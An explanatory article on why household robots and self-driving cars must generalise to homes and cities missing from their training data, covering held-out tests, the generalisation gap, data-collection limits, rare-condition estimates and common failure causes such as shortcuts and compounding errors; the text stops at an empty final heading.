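# Household robots and self-driving cars in unseen homes and cities: why they must generalise and how this is tested

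## What does it mean for a home or a city to be unseen?

A home, street or city is unseen if the developers of a household robot or self-driving car took no training data from it. Training data are the examples from which the machine's software learns to sense its surroundings and act. Developers collect them in a limited number of homes and streets, but customers use the machines in other places. Researchers call the ability to keep working in those places generalisation. They measure it with held-out tests, which take place in locations that the testers deliberately kept out of the training data.

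Suppose a robot has to clear up a kitchen it has never entered. The worktop is black, while those in training were pale, and low sun shines into the camera. An island stands between the table and the sink. The plates are heavy, and the cutlery is kept in a jar. The household has its own preferences about where things go, and people walk through while the robot works. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025), a robot-control model the company tested in homes absent from its training data, gives examples of what a robot must do in such homes. It has to pick up spoons by the handle and plates by the edge, even ones it has never seen, and know that clothes belong in a hamper or closet, not on the bed.

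A new city also looks different to a self-driving car, with unfamiliar buildings, signs, road surfaces and junction shapes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) sort the differences between cities into road geometry, traffic rules and interaction patterns, meaning how road users move around one another given the junctions and the density of traffic. Traffic even drives on opposite sides of the road in Boston and Singapore, the pair of cities they study most closely.

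### Policies and tests

The policy is the learned function that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) write it as π(a | o, l), the probability distribution over actions a given one or more camera images o and an instruction l. A driving policy has the same form, with a route in place of the instruction.

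Many policies are trained by imitation learning. People perform the task, developers record the sensor readings and the people's actions, and training adjusts the policy until its outputs resemble those actions. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, for example, had one person with a virtual-reality headset steer a robot arm through ten demonstrations of putting a carrot on a plate. The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) found evident overfitting in this kind of work, meaning that policies fit their training examples closely and do worse elsewhere. It listed generalisation as an unresolved problem.

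A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build it on a model pretrained on images and text. When told to clean a bedroom, π0.5 first produces a short text step such as "pick up the pillow" and then one second of joint movements. Developers hope the pretraining supplies knowledge of pillows and bedrooms that the robot recordings lack. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) goes further and uses a general-purpose model directly as the policy, without training it specifically to generate movements.

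Zero-shot use means use in a new place with no further training there, as when a car trained in Boston drives in Singapore. Wang and colleagues also retrain a policy in a simulator they build from Singapore's lane map, without recordings of Singapore's drivers. This is cheap compared with sending out a fleet, but it is not zero-shot because the policy has been trained on a simulation of the target city's streets.

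An open-loop test checks a policy by comparing its outputs with recorded behaviour, without carrying them out. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports such a test of SparseDrive, a driving model trained only on recordings from Boston. The model's planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the recorded one in Boston, compared with 1.06, 1.08 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore.

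In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. A trial in a real kitchen is closed-loop because if the gripper knocks over a cup, the next image shows the cup lying on its side. Driving researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulation, for safety. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), they usually use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes that each include one awkward situation.

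Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree in either direction. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, an open-loop test scores the policy in situations the human driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations its own driving leads to. An open-loop test can mark a policy down for a good alternative, such as passing a parked van on a wider line than the human did. It can also overrate a policy because, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. This probably matters more in an unfamiliar city. If a policy misjudges a kerb by thirty centimetres in an open-loop test, it is back on the human driver's line for the next frame, but on a street it would have to carry on from where it was.

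### The generalisation gap

Researchers put a number on the effect of a new place by subtraction:

**generalisation gap = mean success over training places − mean success over unseen places**

For a policy π with success rate S, m training places and n unseen places, this is

G(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ S(π, trainingᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ S(π, unseenⱼ)

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same formula but with expected reward instead of success, because reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn reward. When the score measures error, the order of subtraction is reversed. SparseDrive's mean error over the three Singapore districts is 1.15 metres, so its gap is 1.15 − 0.61 = 0.54 metres.

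Suppose a robot clears the dishes in 95, 90, 90 and 85 per cent of its attempts in four training kitchens, a mean of 90. In five unseen kitchens it manages 85, 80, 75, 70 and 40 per cent, a mean of 70, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Now suppose a second robot averages 50 per cent in training kitchens and 48 in unseen ones. Its gap is only 2 points, but it succeeds less often than the first robot in both sets of kitchens.

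The 2021 survey illustrates this with a policy that acts at random, which is likely to have a gap of zero. It recommends judging policies first by their performance in the test setting and using the gap as a supplement. The gap is useful when the place of use resembles none of the test places. A buyer might then reasonably prefer a policy with a somewhat lower score and a small gap, because its performance has tended to fall less when the surroundings change.

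The mean also obscures the invented robot's result of 40 per cent in one kitchen. Suppose that kitchen is on a houseboat, while the other four unseen kitchens are suburban, like the ones in training. The suburban four average 77.5 per cent, a gap of 12.5 points, while the gap for the houseboat is 50 points. By choosing the mix of kitchens, a tester could report almost any gap between those two, and every kitchen in the test would still count as unseen.

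### A new place or a new kind of place

For a robot trained in suburban kitchens, a new suburban kitchen is roughly another draw from the same distribution, so a test there measures generalisation within that distribution. The survey's example is Procgen, a set of video games in which a policy trains on 200 generated levels and then plays levels from the generator's full range.

The houseboat is a new kind of place for the robot, as a country with left-hand traffic is for a car that has only driven in right-hand traffic. A test in such a place measures performance under distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of situation in training and those in use. Good results in fifty more suburban kitchens would be weak evidence that the robot will work on the houseboat. Operators of automated vehicles also have to separate familiar kinds of place from new ones when they write an operational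 design domain, the list of roads, areas, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive.

Wang and colleagues trained a driving policy by imitation on recordings from Singapore and ran it in a simulated Boston. In one scene, a vehicle keeps to the left, as is correct in Singapore, drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another vehicle head-on after 3.6 seconds. A policy trained in Boston reached its goal in 42 per cent of simulated Singapore scenes. It is unclear how much of that shortfall comes from the change of city, because a policy trained the same way on Singapore's own recordings reached its goal in only 55 per cent. Wang and colleagues also cite Wayve, a British developer of driving software, whose model worked without local recordings in cities similar enough to its training data but needed them in cities with distinctly different traffic.

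However, whether a city is of a new kind depends on what the policy has learned, and a policy can sometimes cope with a change of driving side. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained policies by self-play, in which a policy practises in simulated traffic made up largely of copies of itself and has no human driving to imitate. The training used real maps and randomised the traffic and the way the vehicles handle. On a measure of how closely driving resembles that of recorded humans, a policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore's maps. Wu and colleagues conclude that the American policy had learned to follow whichever way the lanes run.

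That result is limited because the policy received lane maps and exact positions but no camera images, so Singapore's appearance could not affect it, and each score averages only about 100 scenes. Self-play alone does not seem to explain the result. When Wang and colleagues added self-play on Boston's streets to their Boston policy, its success rate in Singapore stayed well below the rate achieved by practising on Singapore's own map. Wu and colleagues credit their randomisation, which is plausible, but the two groups' methods differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

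### Image, instruction or movement

Even "a new place of a familiar kind" can mean a small change or a large one. In *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) object that a new countertop colour and a new kitchen layout can both make a task "unseen", although the new layout is far harder for the policy. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already split the generalisation gap into factors such as lighting and camera position, and found that the factors ranked the same in difficulty in simulation and on a real robot.

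Gao, Belkhale and colleagues' taxonomy, STAR-Gen, is a more thorough attempt. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate" at a particular sink, and classifies any change to that task by its effect on the policy's inputs and required outputs:

- A visual change alters the first camera image.
- A semantic change alters the wording of the instruction.
- A behavioural change alters the actions that an expert would take.

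A change can be visual, semantic, behavioural or any combination of the three, which gives seven categories. STAR-Gen lists 22 finer axes under them. Asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is a purely semantic change, because only the instruction differs. Moving the carrot is visual and behavioural, because it changes the image and the motion the robot needs to make. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three, because it changes the image, the instruction and the grip.

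Gao, Belkhale and colleagues tested three open-source vision-language-action models on four such tasks, after training each model on demonstrations at the same sink used for the tests. Added together, their counts come to 51 successes in 60 attempts at the unchanged tasks, 108 in 225 when only the image changed and 62 in 240 when only the wording changed. The models date from 2024, so the differences between these success rates are more informative than the rates themselves. Success fell even though the robot was not moved to a new home.

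A task's category also depends on what the tester compares it with. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues built a tool that finds the training examples most similar to a test task and uses a vision-language model to label the differences. They ran it on 35 tasks from the STAR-Gen tests. None of the examples it retrieved from Bridge V2, the large public dataset used to train the three models, contained exactly the movement that a test task needed, so every task would have counted as behavioural. The labels mostly agreed with the original ones only after the demonstrations of the base tasks were added to the comparison.

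Some everyday cases are even harder to categorise. A cupboard with no handle looks different and the robot has to open it differently, so the change is both visual and behavioural. But some handleless doors spring open when pushed and others must be pulled at the edge, and the two kinds can look identical. When they do, the change from one to the other is only behavioural. The robot cannot tell from the first image which kind it faces, so it has to try one movement and react to the result. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for their tool to detect differences like this, which appear only once the robot acts.

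STAR-Gen covers robot manipulation, but its definitions can also be applied to cars. A faded lane marking is only a visual change as long as a good driver would keep to the same line. If the paint is so faint that a good driver would slow down or follow the car ahead, the change is also behavioural. A tiny amount of extra fading may be enough to move from the first case to the second.

A home that supplied training data is seen by definition, but a robot can still face a scene there that its training data did not contain. For example, someone may move the sofa. If the sofa is in the background while the robot loads the dishwasher, the change is only visual. If it blocks the way to the dishwasher, the robot needs a different path, so the change is also behavioural. If the instruction was to put a cushion on the sofa by the window, and the sofa is no longer by the window, the wording has to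 change as well.

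## Why can developers not train on every place where the machine will work?

If developers could record every home and street in advance, their machines would hardly need to generalise. The argument that they cannot rests on four claims: there are far more places than anyone can record, places change after they are recorded, recording is expensive and intrudes on privacy in homes, and even a long recording of one place can miss rare conditions. A machine at work will therefore meet situations that are missing from its training data. Recent data collection has weakened the first claim, which is the most familiar, more than the others.

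### The number of homes

The United States had about 149 million housing units in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2026). Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, or about one for every 1.5 million in the country. Research datasets are similar in size. *OSCAR* (2026), a model that predicts how a scene will change as a robot acts, draws on several, including DROID, a collection of robot recordings from 564 scenes, and EPIC-Kitchens, for which people wore head cameras while cooking in 45 home kitchens in four cities.

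A person with a camera can reach more homes than a robot can. The robot company Sunday had people wear sensor gloves while doing housework, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported about 10 million recorded routines from more than 500 homes. In the largest such effort, the humanoid robot maker Figure pays people to film their chores through an app. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and 16 million videos. Even if every download came from a different American home, the app would have reached one American home in 566.

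The app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Figure finds 116 distinct environments in every 1,000 hours. If that ratio held, the app would add about 5,000 environments a day and take 82 years to match the number of American homes. Meanwhile, the country adds about 3,900 homes a day. But the company says it is on a path to grow a hundredfold, which would cut the 82 years to about ten months.

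So filming that many places might someday be possible, but the ratio probably would not hold. Reka, an AI company that sells similar recordings, points out that the number of environments rises with the number of people filming, not with the hours they film. Recording every home would require a willing person in each one.

Video of people also lacks the robot's own movements. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure used only video of people to train a robot to walk through cluttered rooms to a named place. The result covered only walking, so it doesn't show how well video alone can teach a robot to handle dishes in an unfamiliar home.

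### Changes after the recording

A recording shows a place as it was on one day, and the place can change afterwards. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about a million homes that had been rented or sold but whose new occupants had not yet moved in. If a developer had filmed those homes under the previous occupants, the recordings would still show the walls correctly, but much of the furniture would be out of date. A street can also change overnight if a road crew closes a lane.

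A single kitchen can look different in more ways than a developer can film, even if the furniture stays the same. If ten things about it vary, such as the height of the sun, the blinds, the lamps and the clutter on the worktop, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Filming each one for a minute would take more than 18 years without a break.

A developer does not need to record every combination. Filming the kitchen in an ordinary state and then changing one factor at a time takes only 1 + (10 × 4) = 41 recordings. These would be enough if the policy learned the effect of each factor separately and the effects never interacted. The policy would still have to generalise within that one room, because it would face millions of combinations missing from its training data. Some effects do interact, however. For example, low sun may do no harm on a dry worktop, but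 its glare on a wet one can hide a knife.

### Money and privacy

Figure has paid its contributors $15 million so far. They probably number somewhere between the app's 44,000 weekly users and its 264,000 downloads, so the average payment is between about $57 and $341. Paying one person in every American home at those rates would cost between $8.5 billion and $51 billion. The true cost could well be higher, because some people who film chores work where pay is lower, such as the men and women across India described in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* (Hadid, 2026).

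A large industry could perhaps afford that sum, since Figure alone plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the next twelve months. But the sum would pay for filming the homes only once, and they would keep changing afterwards.

Recording with a robot is harder, because somebody has to bring the machine and operate it. Physical Intelligence recorded in a wider range of homes with surface-mounted arms than with its wheeled robots, because the arms are much lighter. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues say the usual method, collecting human driving data in each new city and retraining on it, is slow and expensive.

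Homes also contain things that people do not want strangers to see. Babiloni (2026), in *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar*, an article on what robot vacuum cleaners learn about their owners, begins with a picture of a woman on a toilet, which appeared on Facebook in 2020. Antipov (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, describes Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that sends a humanoid robot to clean a flat for $30. A person controls the robot, and its cameras record the rooms and the residents for training. Residents cannot switch the cameras off during the cleaning.

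Reka takes more care with its 10,865 hours of household video, which it has published for anyone to use. It pays collectors who opt in, and tells them to film other adults only with their agreement. Software checks each clip for details such as a face in a mirror or a name on a prescription label, and a human reviewer blurs or drops whatever it flags. The company admits that this screening "is not perfect". Some households will refuse to take part at any price. If those households differ from the ones that agree, perhaps because they have small children or a lodger, the data will under-represent homes like theirs however many hours the developer collects.

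### Rare conditions and the Good-Turing estimate

Some conditions are missing from the data because they did not occur during recording. If glare fills a kitchen on one day in a hundred, a developer who records on 30 randomly chosen days has a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of missing it, and would need about 300 days to cut that chance to 5 per cent. *SCOUT* (2025), a method for checking which situations a driving dataset covers, similarly starts from the premise that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical.

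*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) lists conditions that a self-driving car is meant to handle but that driving datasets may cover poorly, such as night, glare, dense crowds and pedestrians half hidden by vehicles. In its test of pedestrian detection, a random sample of the available test data revealed 34.0 per cent of the critical failures, while a sample chosen for risk revealed 98.5 per cent. Choosing data deliberately helps, but only with conditions that somebody has thought of and that the data already contain.

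Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. The standard method dates from 1953 and takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Say a team photographs the taps in 200 kitchens. Three common types account for 180 of them. Of the rarer types, two turn up three times each, three turn up twice each and eight turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate for the next kitchen is then

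**chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations = 8 ÷ 200 = 4 per cent**

Eight of the 200 kitchens in the sample have a type of tap found in none of the others. Each of those taps would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199 kitchens, so the next kitchen should have a new type of tap about as often, or 4 per cent of the time. Across 149 million homes, that is about six million with a type of tap that the team has never seen.

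In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) work through a small example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. They set the true chance that the next answer will have a new meaning at 0.21. The 15 answers fall into six meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimated chance is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.20. That is close, but the estimate would have been 0.27 if four meanings had occurred once, or 0.13 if only two had. Vipulanandan and colleagues call such estimates fragile in small samples.

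An estimate from 200 kitchens can still be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the expected squared error is about 0.61 ÷ n in the worst case, where n is the number of observations. For n = 200, the typical error can be as large as 5.5 percentage points, more than the 4 per cent estimate itself.

A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types will appear if the team goes on looking. Write Φ₁ for the number of types seen once, Φ₂ for those seen twice and so on, and let t be the size of the extra sample as a fraction of the original:

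**new types ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …**

For 100 more kitchens, t is 0.5, which gives 4 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 3.5 new types of tap. The formula can become unstable once the extra sample is larger than the original, so the team cannot work out from 200 kitchens how many types it would find in a million.

One photograph of a tap may also be too little to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing method to machine learning by also counting situations that appear in the data too few times for the system to be reliable. If a robot needs at least three examples of each type of tap, the estimated chance that the next kitchen has a type with fewer than three is (8 + 6 + 6) ÷ 200 = 10 per cent. The eight, as before, is for types never seen, and the two sixes are for types seen once and types seen twice.

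All these estimates assume that the next kitchen comes from the same distribution as the sample. If the 200 kitchens were all in California, the 4 per cent would apply to other Californian kitchens but could be badly wrong in Osaka. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, even when the distribution stays the same, no estimator of the unseen share converges on the right answer for every possible distribution.

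The robot may still turn on a new type of tap at the first attempt, as most visitors would. The estimate covers how often the robot will need to generalise, not how often it will succeed.

### A robot with one home, a fleet with one city

A household robot usually serves one family, so it could arguably learn that home's taps and cupboards instead of having to cope with those in 149 million homes. Over months, it could also gather more data about its own kitchen than any developer would.

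In 2025, Physical Intelligence compared a control model whose training data included the test homes with a model trained on 104 other locations. The two did about equally well at four household tasks, such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, so training on the test homes added little once the other training was broad enough. A third model, trained on robot data from the test homes without the usual mixture of data from other robots, written subtasks and the web, did significantly worse. The test homes were mock-ups, but the experiment suggests that a robot needs broad experience even to learn a single home well.

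A robot also has no data from a customer's home on its first day there, so either somebody has to demonstrate the work or the robot has to attempt it unprepared. The 400 hours from about 100 homes come to roughly four hours per home. At that rate, a million customers would need four million hours of demonstrations, or about 2,000 people working full time for a year. Some of that data would go out of date whenever a family replaced its dishwasher or moved house.

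The case for training on every place looks stronger for cars, because a fleet that stays in one city can map every lane and drive each street thousands of times. Operators of driverless services do confine them to approved areas, where the cars avoid unfamiliar junction layouts and never have to switch to the other side of the road. But a map made in March does not show a trench dug in April, and no map shows a child about to step out from behind a van. The cars will also still meet conditions that are rare in that city. To open in a second city, the operator must repeat much of the work, and Wang and colleagues describe expansion today as largely a city-by-city effort.

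Both proposals narrow the range of situations that the machine has to handle, which helps, and for a car may be enough to make a service workable. But the machine still has to generalise as the place it knows changes over time, and its developer still has to pay for each additional place.

### Covering, adapting and going in unprepared

Developers can respond in three ways, which they often combine. One is to record as many places as possible in advance, as Figure is trying to do. The more varied the recordings, the more likely a new home is to resemble one of them, although experiments are needed to show how much each extra home improves performance. The robot must still generalise to every home outside the data, to new combinations of familiar features and to whatever has changed since the filming. A typical home may differ only slightly from those recorded, but the houseboat from the earlier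 example would still be very different from all of them.

A developer can also adapt the policy on arrival, as Wang and colleagues did when they retrained their Boston policy for Singapore. They used Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density to generate 25,600 traffic scenes for self-play. The reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and minus 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. They also penalised departures from the Boston policy, to discourage changes that did not increase the reward. The policy's success rate in Singapore rose from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent. Its driving also became more like that of Singapore's human drivers, with its score on a standard measure of realism rising from 0.679 to about 0.765.

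The car in that experiment could practise before its first journey because the city's map already existed. Few homes have such a map, so a robot usually has to go in and look around before it can adapt. Until it has adapted, it depends on what it learned elsewhere, so it must generalise well enough to be safe, though perhaps slow and clumsy, during its first hours. It must generalise again whenever the home changes faster than it can relearn. The policy adapted to Singapore, like Wu and colleagues' policies, received no camera images.

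Zero-shot use demands the most of a policy, which has to cope with the layout, objects and light from the first minute. Developers still have to collect data elsewhere. In the first phase of training π0.5, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and the web. Physical Intelligence chose this mixture because it thought that collecting more robot data could not feasibly cover the plausible versions of a long task, such as cleaning a kitchen. A robot with no local training usually has no local test results either, so its buyer has to judge it by how well it did in other people's homes.

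## Why does a learned policy fail when the scene looks different?

A policy can learn to rely on anything in its training places that helps it match the demonstrations, including coincidences that do not hold elsewhere. In a new place, it may misread the camera image, follow a cue that no longer works or repeat a movement that no longer fits, and one early mistake can lead to many more.

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. Recent vision-language-action models succeed in more than 95 per cent of its test attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. It made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made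 seven kinds of change, including to the camera, the lighting and the robot arm's starting pose. Both papers tested models trained only on the unchanged tasks.

### Misread objects and surfaces

A glass hob that reflects a red lamp can look switched on, so a cleaning robot may not wipe it. A strip of tar that shines in low sun can look like a lane line, and a self-driving car may steer along it.

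Experiments on real robot arms suggest that perception causes a large share of failures under new light, clutter or camera angles. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) trained arms on three tasks, including putting a pen in a cup and opening a tap, with 200 demonstrations of each. They then added pictures of still scenes and trained the vision part of the policy to represent two pictures similarly if they showed the same scene from different angles or in different light, and differently if they showed different scenes. This raised the average success rate by about 40 per cent over plain imitation. The extra pictures contained no robot movements, so the gain must have come from how the policy processed its images. The size of the gain is uncertain because each method had only 20 real-world trials.

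A second camera can make up for a bad view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera stays close to the object, so changes in the room's lighting affect its view less.

A policy can recognise the right object and still fail the task. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested several models on 50 simulated tasks, some with objects absent from the models' final training data, such as a wheel in place of a plate. Most models built on a vision-language model moved the gripper to the right object in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts, but completed the task far less often. In some cases, replacing the plate with something unfamiliar also made models worse at grasping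 a familiar carrot. The figures for reaching the right object somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognise it, because many scenes contained only the two objects named in the instruction.

### Cues that held only in training

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right action in the places used for training but not everywhere. If every training kitchen keeps its cutlery in the drawer beside the sink, a robot's policy can match the demonstrations by opening that drawer regardless of what it contains. It will then open the same drawer in a home that keeps its cutlery in a jar. If every stop sign in the training city stands next to a white line across the road, a car's policy may come to depend on the line and drive past a stop sign where the paint has worn away.

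Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source vision-language-action model, could select its task from the arrangement of the scene alone. When they replaced the instruction with a blank, the model's success rate on LIBERO's object-moving tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in scenes where the training demonstrations had always moved the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup.

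Newer models follow instructions better, but unevenly. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the robot starts from an identical image each time and only the instruction changes. The paper's model, also called CogACT2, pressed or lifted a stapler as instructed in every attempt. When told to stack three coloured blocks in a particular order, it succeeded in 10.8 per cent of attempts. There are six possible orders, so a policy that stacked perfectly but ignored the requested order would score about 17 per cent. Neither CogACT2 nor any of the eight other models in the comparison reached that figure.

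A learned policy can come to rely on the background of its training scenes, even a plain one. Liang and colleagues list results for Fast-WAM, a model with no earlier training on robot data, on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. After training on tidy scenes alone, it succeeded in 77.8 per cent of tidy test scenes but only 1.9 per cent of scenes with random clutter, textures, lighting and table heights. When its training also included varied scenes, it succeeded in 91.8 per cent of the random ones. The model could do the tasks in varied scenes, but tidy demonstrations alone gave it no way to separate the task from the background.

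### Memorised movements

Zhou and colleagues describe a robot whose task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle had been. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made almost the same movement as before.

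In simulation, OpenVLA and π0, two models from 2024, failed completely once the target object was moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's length units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. In a home, such a policy might reach for the kettle where one stood in the training kitchens and knock over a vase.

A driving policy can likewise repeat behaviour or routes it learned in another city. For example, the policy trained in Singapore kept left in Boston. Some sidewalk robots have also repeated routes from their training.

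A policy that has memorised movements can look skilled while the test resembles its training. Zhou and colleagues report that one model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. If the model had learned the two actions as separate skills, it should have succeeded in at least some of the combined attempts.

### Confident and wrong

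A policy that fails in an unfamiliar scene often gives no sign of doubt. Part of the reason lies in how many networks turn internal scores into probabilities. Suppose a car's perception system can label an object as a lorry, a car or a cyclist. It computes a score z for each label and converts the scores with the softmax formula:

**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)**

Suppose a self-driving car's classifier gives an object scores of 6 for lorry, 2 for car and 1 for cyclist. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities and gives lorry 97.6 per cent. A horse-drawn carriage resembles none of the three, and its scores are −4, −8 and −9. Lorry still gets 97.6 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The probability therefore doesn't reflect how low the scores are, which might have served as a warning. The self-driving car may then predict that the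 carriage will move like a lorry, and leave too little room for the horse.

A household robot can make the same mistake with a thin glass vase if the only objects of that shape in its training data were plastic bottles. It grips the vase firmly because a firm grip was right for the bottles.

Many robot policies have no labels and output movements directly. CogACT2, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of 30 actions. It produces a sequence whatever the camera shows. Unless the training data include stopping or asking for help, a policy trained by imitation has no example of what to do in an unfamiliar scene. This may be why the robot with the nonsense instruction carried on as usual.

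### Standing where the next skill cannot work

A mobile robot has to drive into position before it can use its arms. If it parks too close to a dishwasher, the door will hit its base. If it stands too far to one side, the handle may appear in a part of the image where handles rarely appeared during training. A car can also stop where its next manoeuvre is impossible, for example too close behind a parked van to steer round it.

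To measure how much a robot's position matters, Zheng, Cao and Liu (2026), in *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies*, ran four manipulation policies from the same 100 positions around a simulated refrigerator. The good and bad positions differed from policy to policy. They then trained a controller to predict, from the robot's current view, where a given policy would succeed. The controller drove the robot to a suitable position, and the unchanged policy then took over.

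In two simulated kitchens absent from training, π0.5 closed the refrigerator in 47.2 per cent of attempts from the robot's starting position and 82.2 per cent after the controller had moved the robot. π0's success rate rose from 5.0 to 55.0 per cent. Some of the gain came from driving closer, since the robot started up to 2.5 metres away. But stopping about 1.3 metres from the refrigerator, a distance that had worked well in the earlier trials, gave a success rate 30.5 percentage points below the full method's, so distance alone does not explain the gain.

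Repositioning the robot raised the average success rate across eight tasks, including closing an oven and a dishwasher, from 19.2 to 47.0 per cent. Opening a refrigerator still succeeded only 16.1 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues did not test physical robots, whose wheels slip and whose depth estimates are worse. Still, the results suggest that a robot can fail in a new kitchen even though its arm policy would work from a different position nearby.

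### How small errors grow

Demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent person got into. If a robot reaching for a cup drifts two centimetres from the demonstrator's path, its camera shows a view missing from the demonstrations, so its next movement is less reliable and may take it further off. A car that drifts towards the kerb has the same problem if the recorded drivers never had to recover from that position.

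Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and let T be the number of steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. Because it can, the expected number may grow as εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100:

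**without compounding: εT = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes**

**with compounding: up to εT² = 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes**

The expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length because one mistake can spoil every step after it. If a policy never recovers, its first mistake comes at step t with a chance of about ε and spoils T − t + 1 steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, summing over all the steps gives 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5 mistakes. That is half the limit of 10, but doubling the task to 200 steps still roughly quadruples the total, to about 20.

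*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and εT², since a policy cannot make more than T mistakes in T steps, and attributes the squared term to the policy being unable to get back on track. Ross and Bagnell showed that no better general limit is possible for plain imitation, as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) recounts. The limit describes the worst case, and mistakes do less harm in many chores. A robot that misses a spot while wiping a table can still wipe the rest.

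An open-loop test estimates something close to ε, so it could miss the difference between 0.1 and 10. In an unseen home, ε is also likely to be higher, because the robot would encounter unfamiliar views even on the path a demonstrator would take. If ε rose to 0.005, the figure without compounding would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the limit with compounding would rise from 10 to 50.

One remedy is to let the policy act, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced this method, called DAgger, and tested it on steering in a car-racing game. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces T² in the limit with μT, where a single mistake loses at most μ steps if the expert takes over straight afterwards.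 For a task of 100 steps, if μ is 3 and the error rate is still 0.001 in the situations the policy itself reaches, the limit falls from 10 to 0.3. But DAgger cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case, where the expert cannot undo the mistake, such as when a robot smashes a glass.

Errors also compound across the stages of a chore. Suppose clearing a table has ten stages, and the robot must complete every one. If it has a 95 per cent chance of completing each stage, it finishes the chore about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a new home lowers that chance to 85 per cent, the robot finishes about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰).

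That calculation assumes the robot gets only one attempt at each stage. If it could notice each failure and try once more with the same chance of success, its chance of completing each stage would rise from 85 to 97.75 per cent, and it would finish the whole task about 80 per cent of the time. A policy that replays a memorised movement would gain much less, because it would reach for the same wrong spot again.

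### Which changes do the most harm

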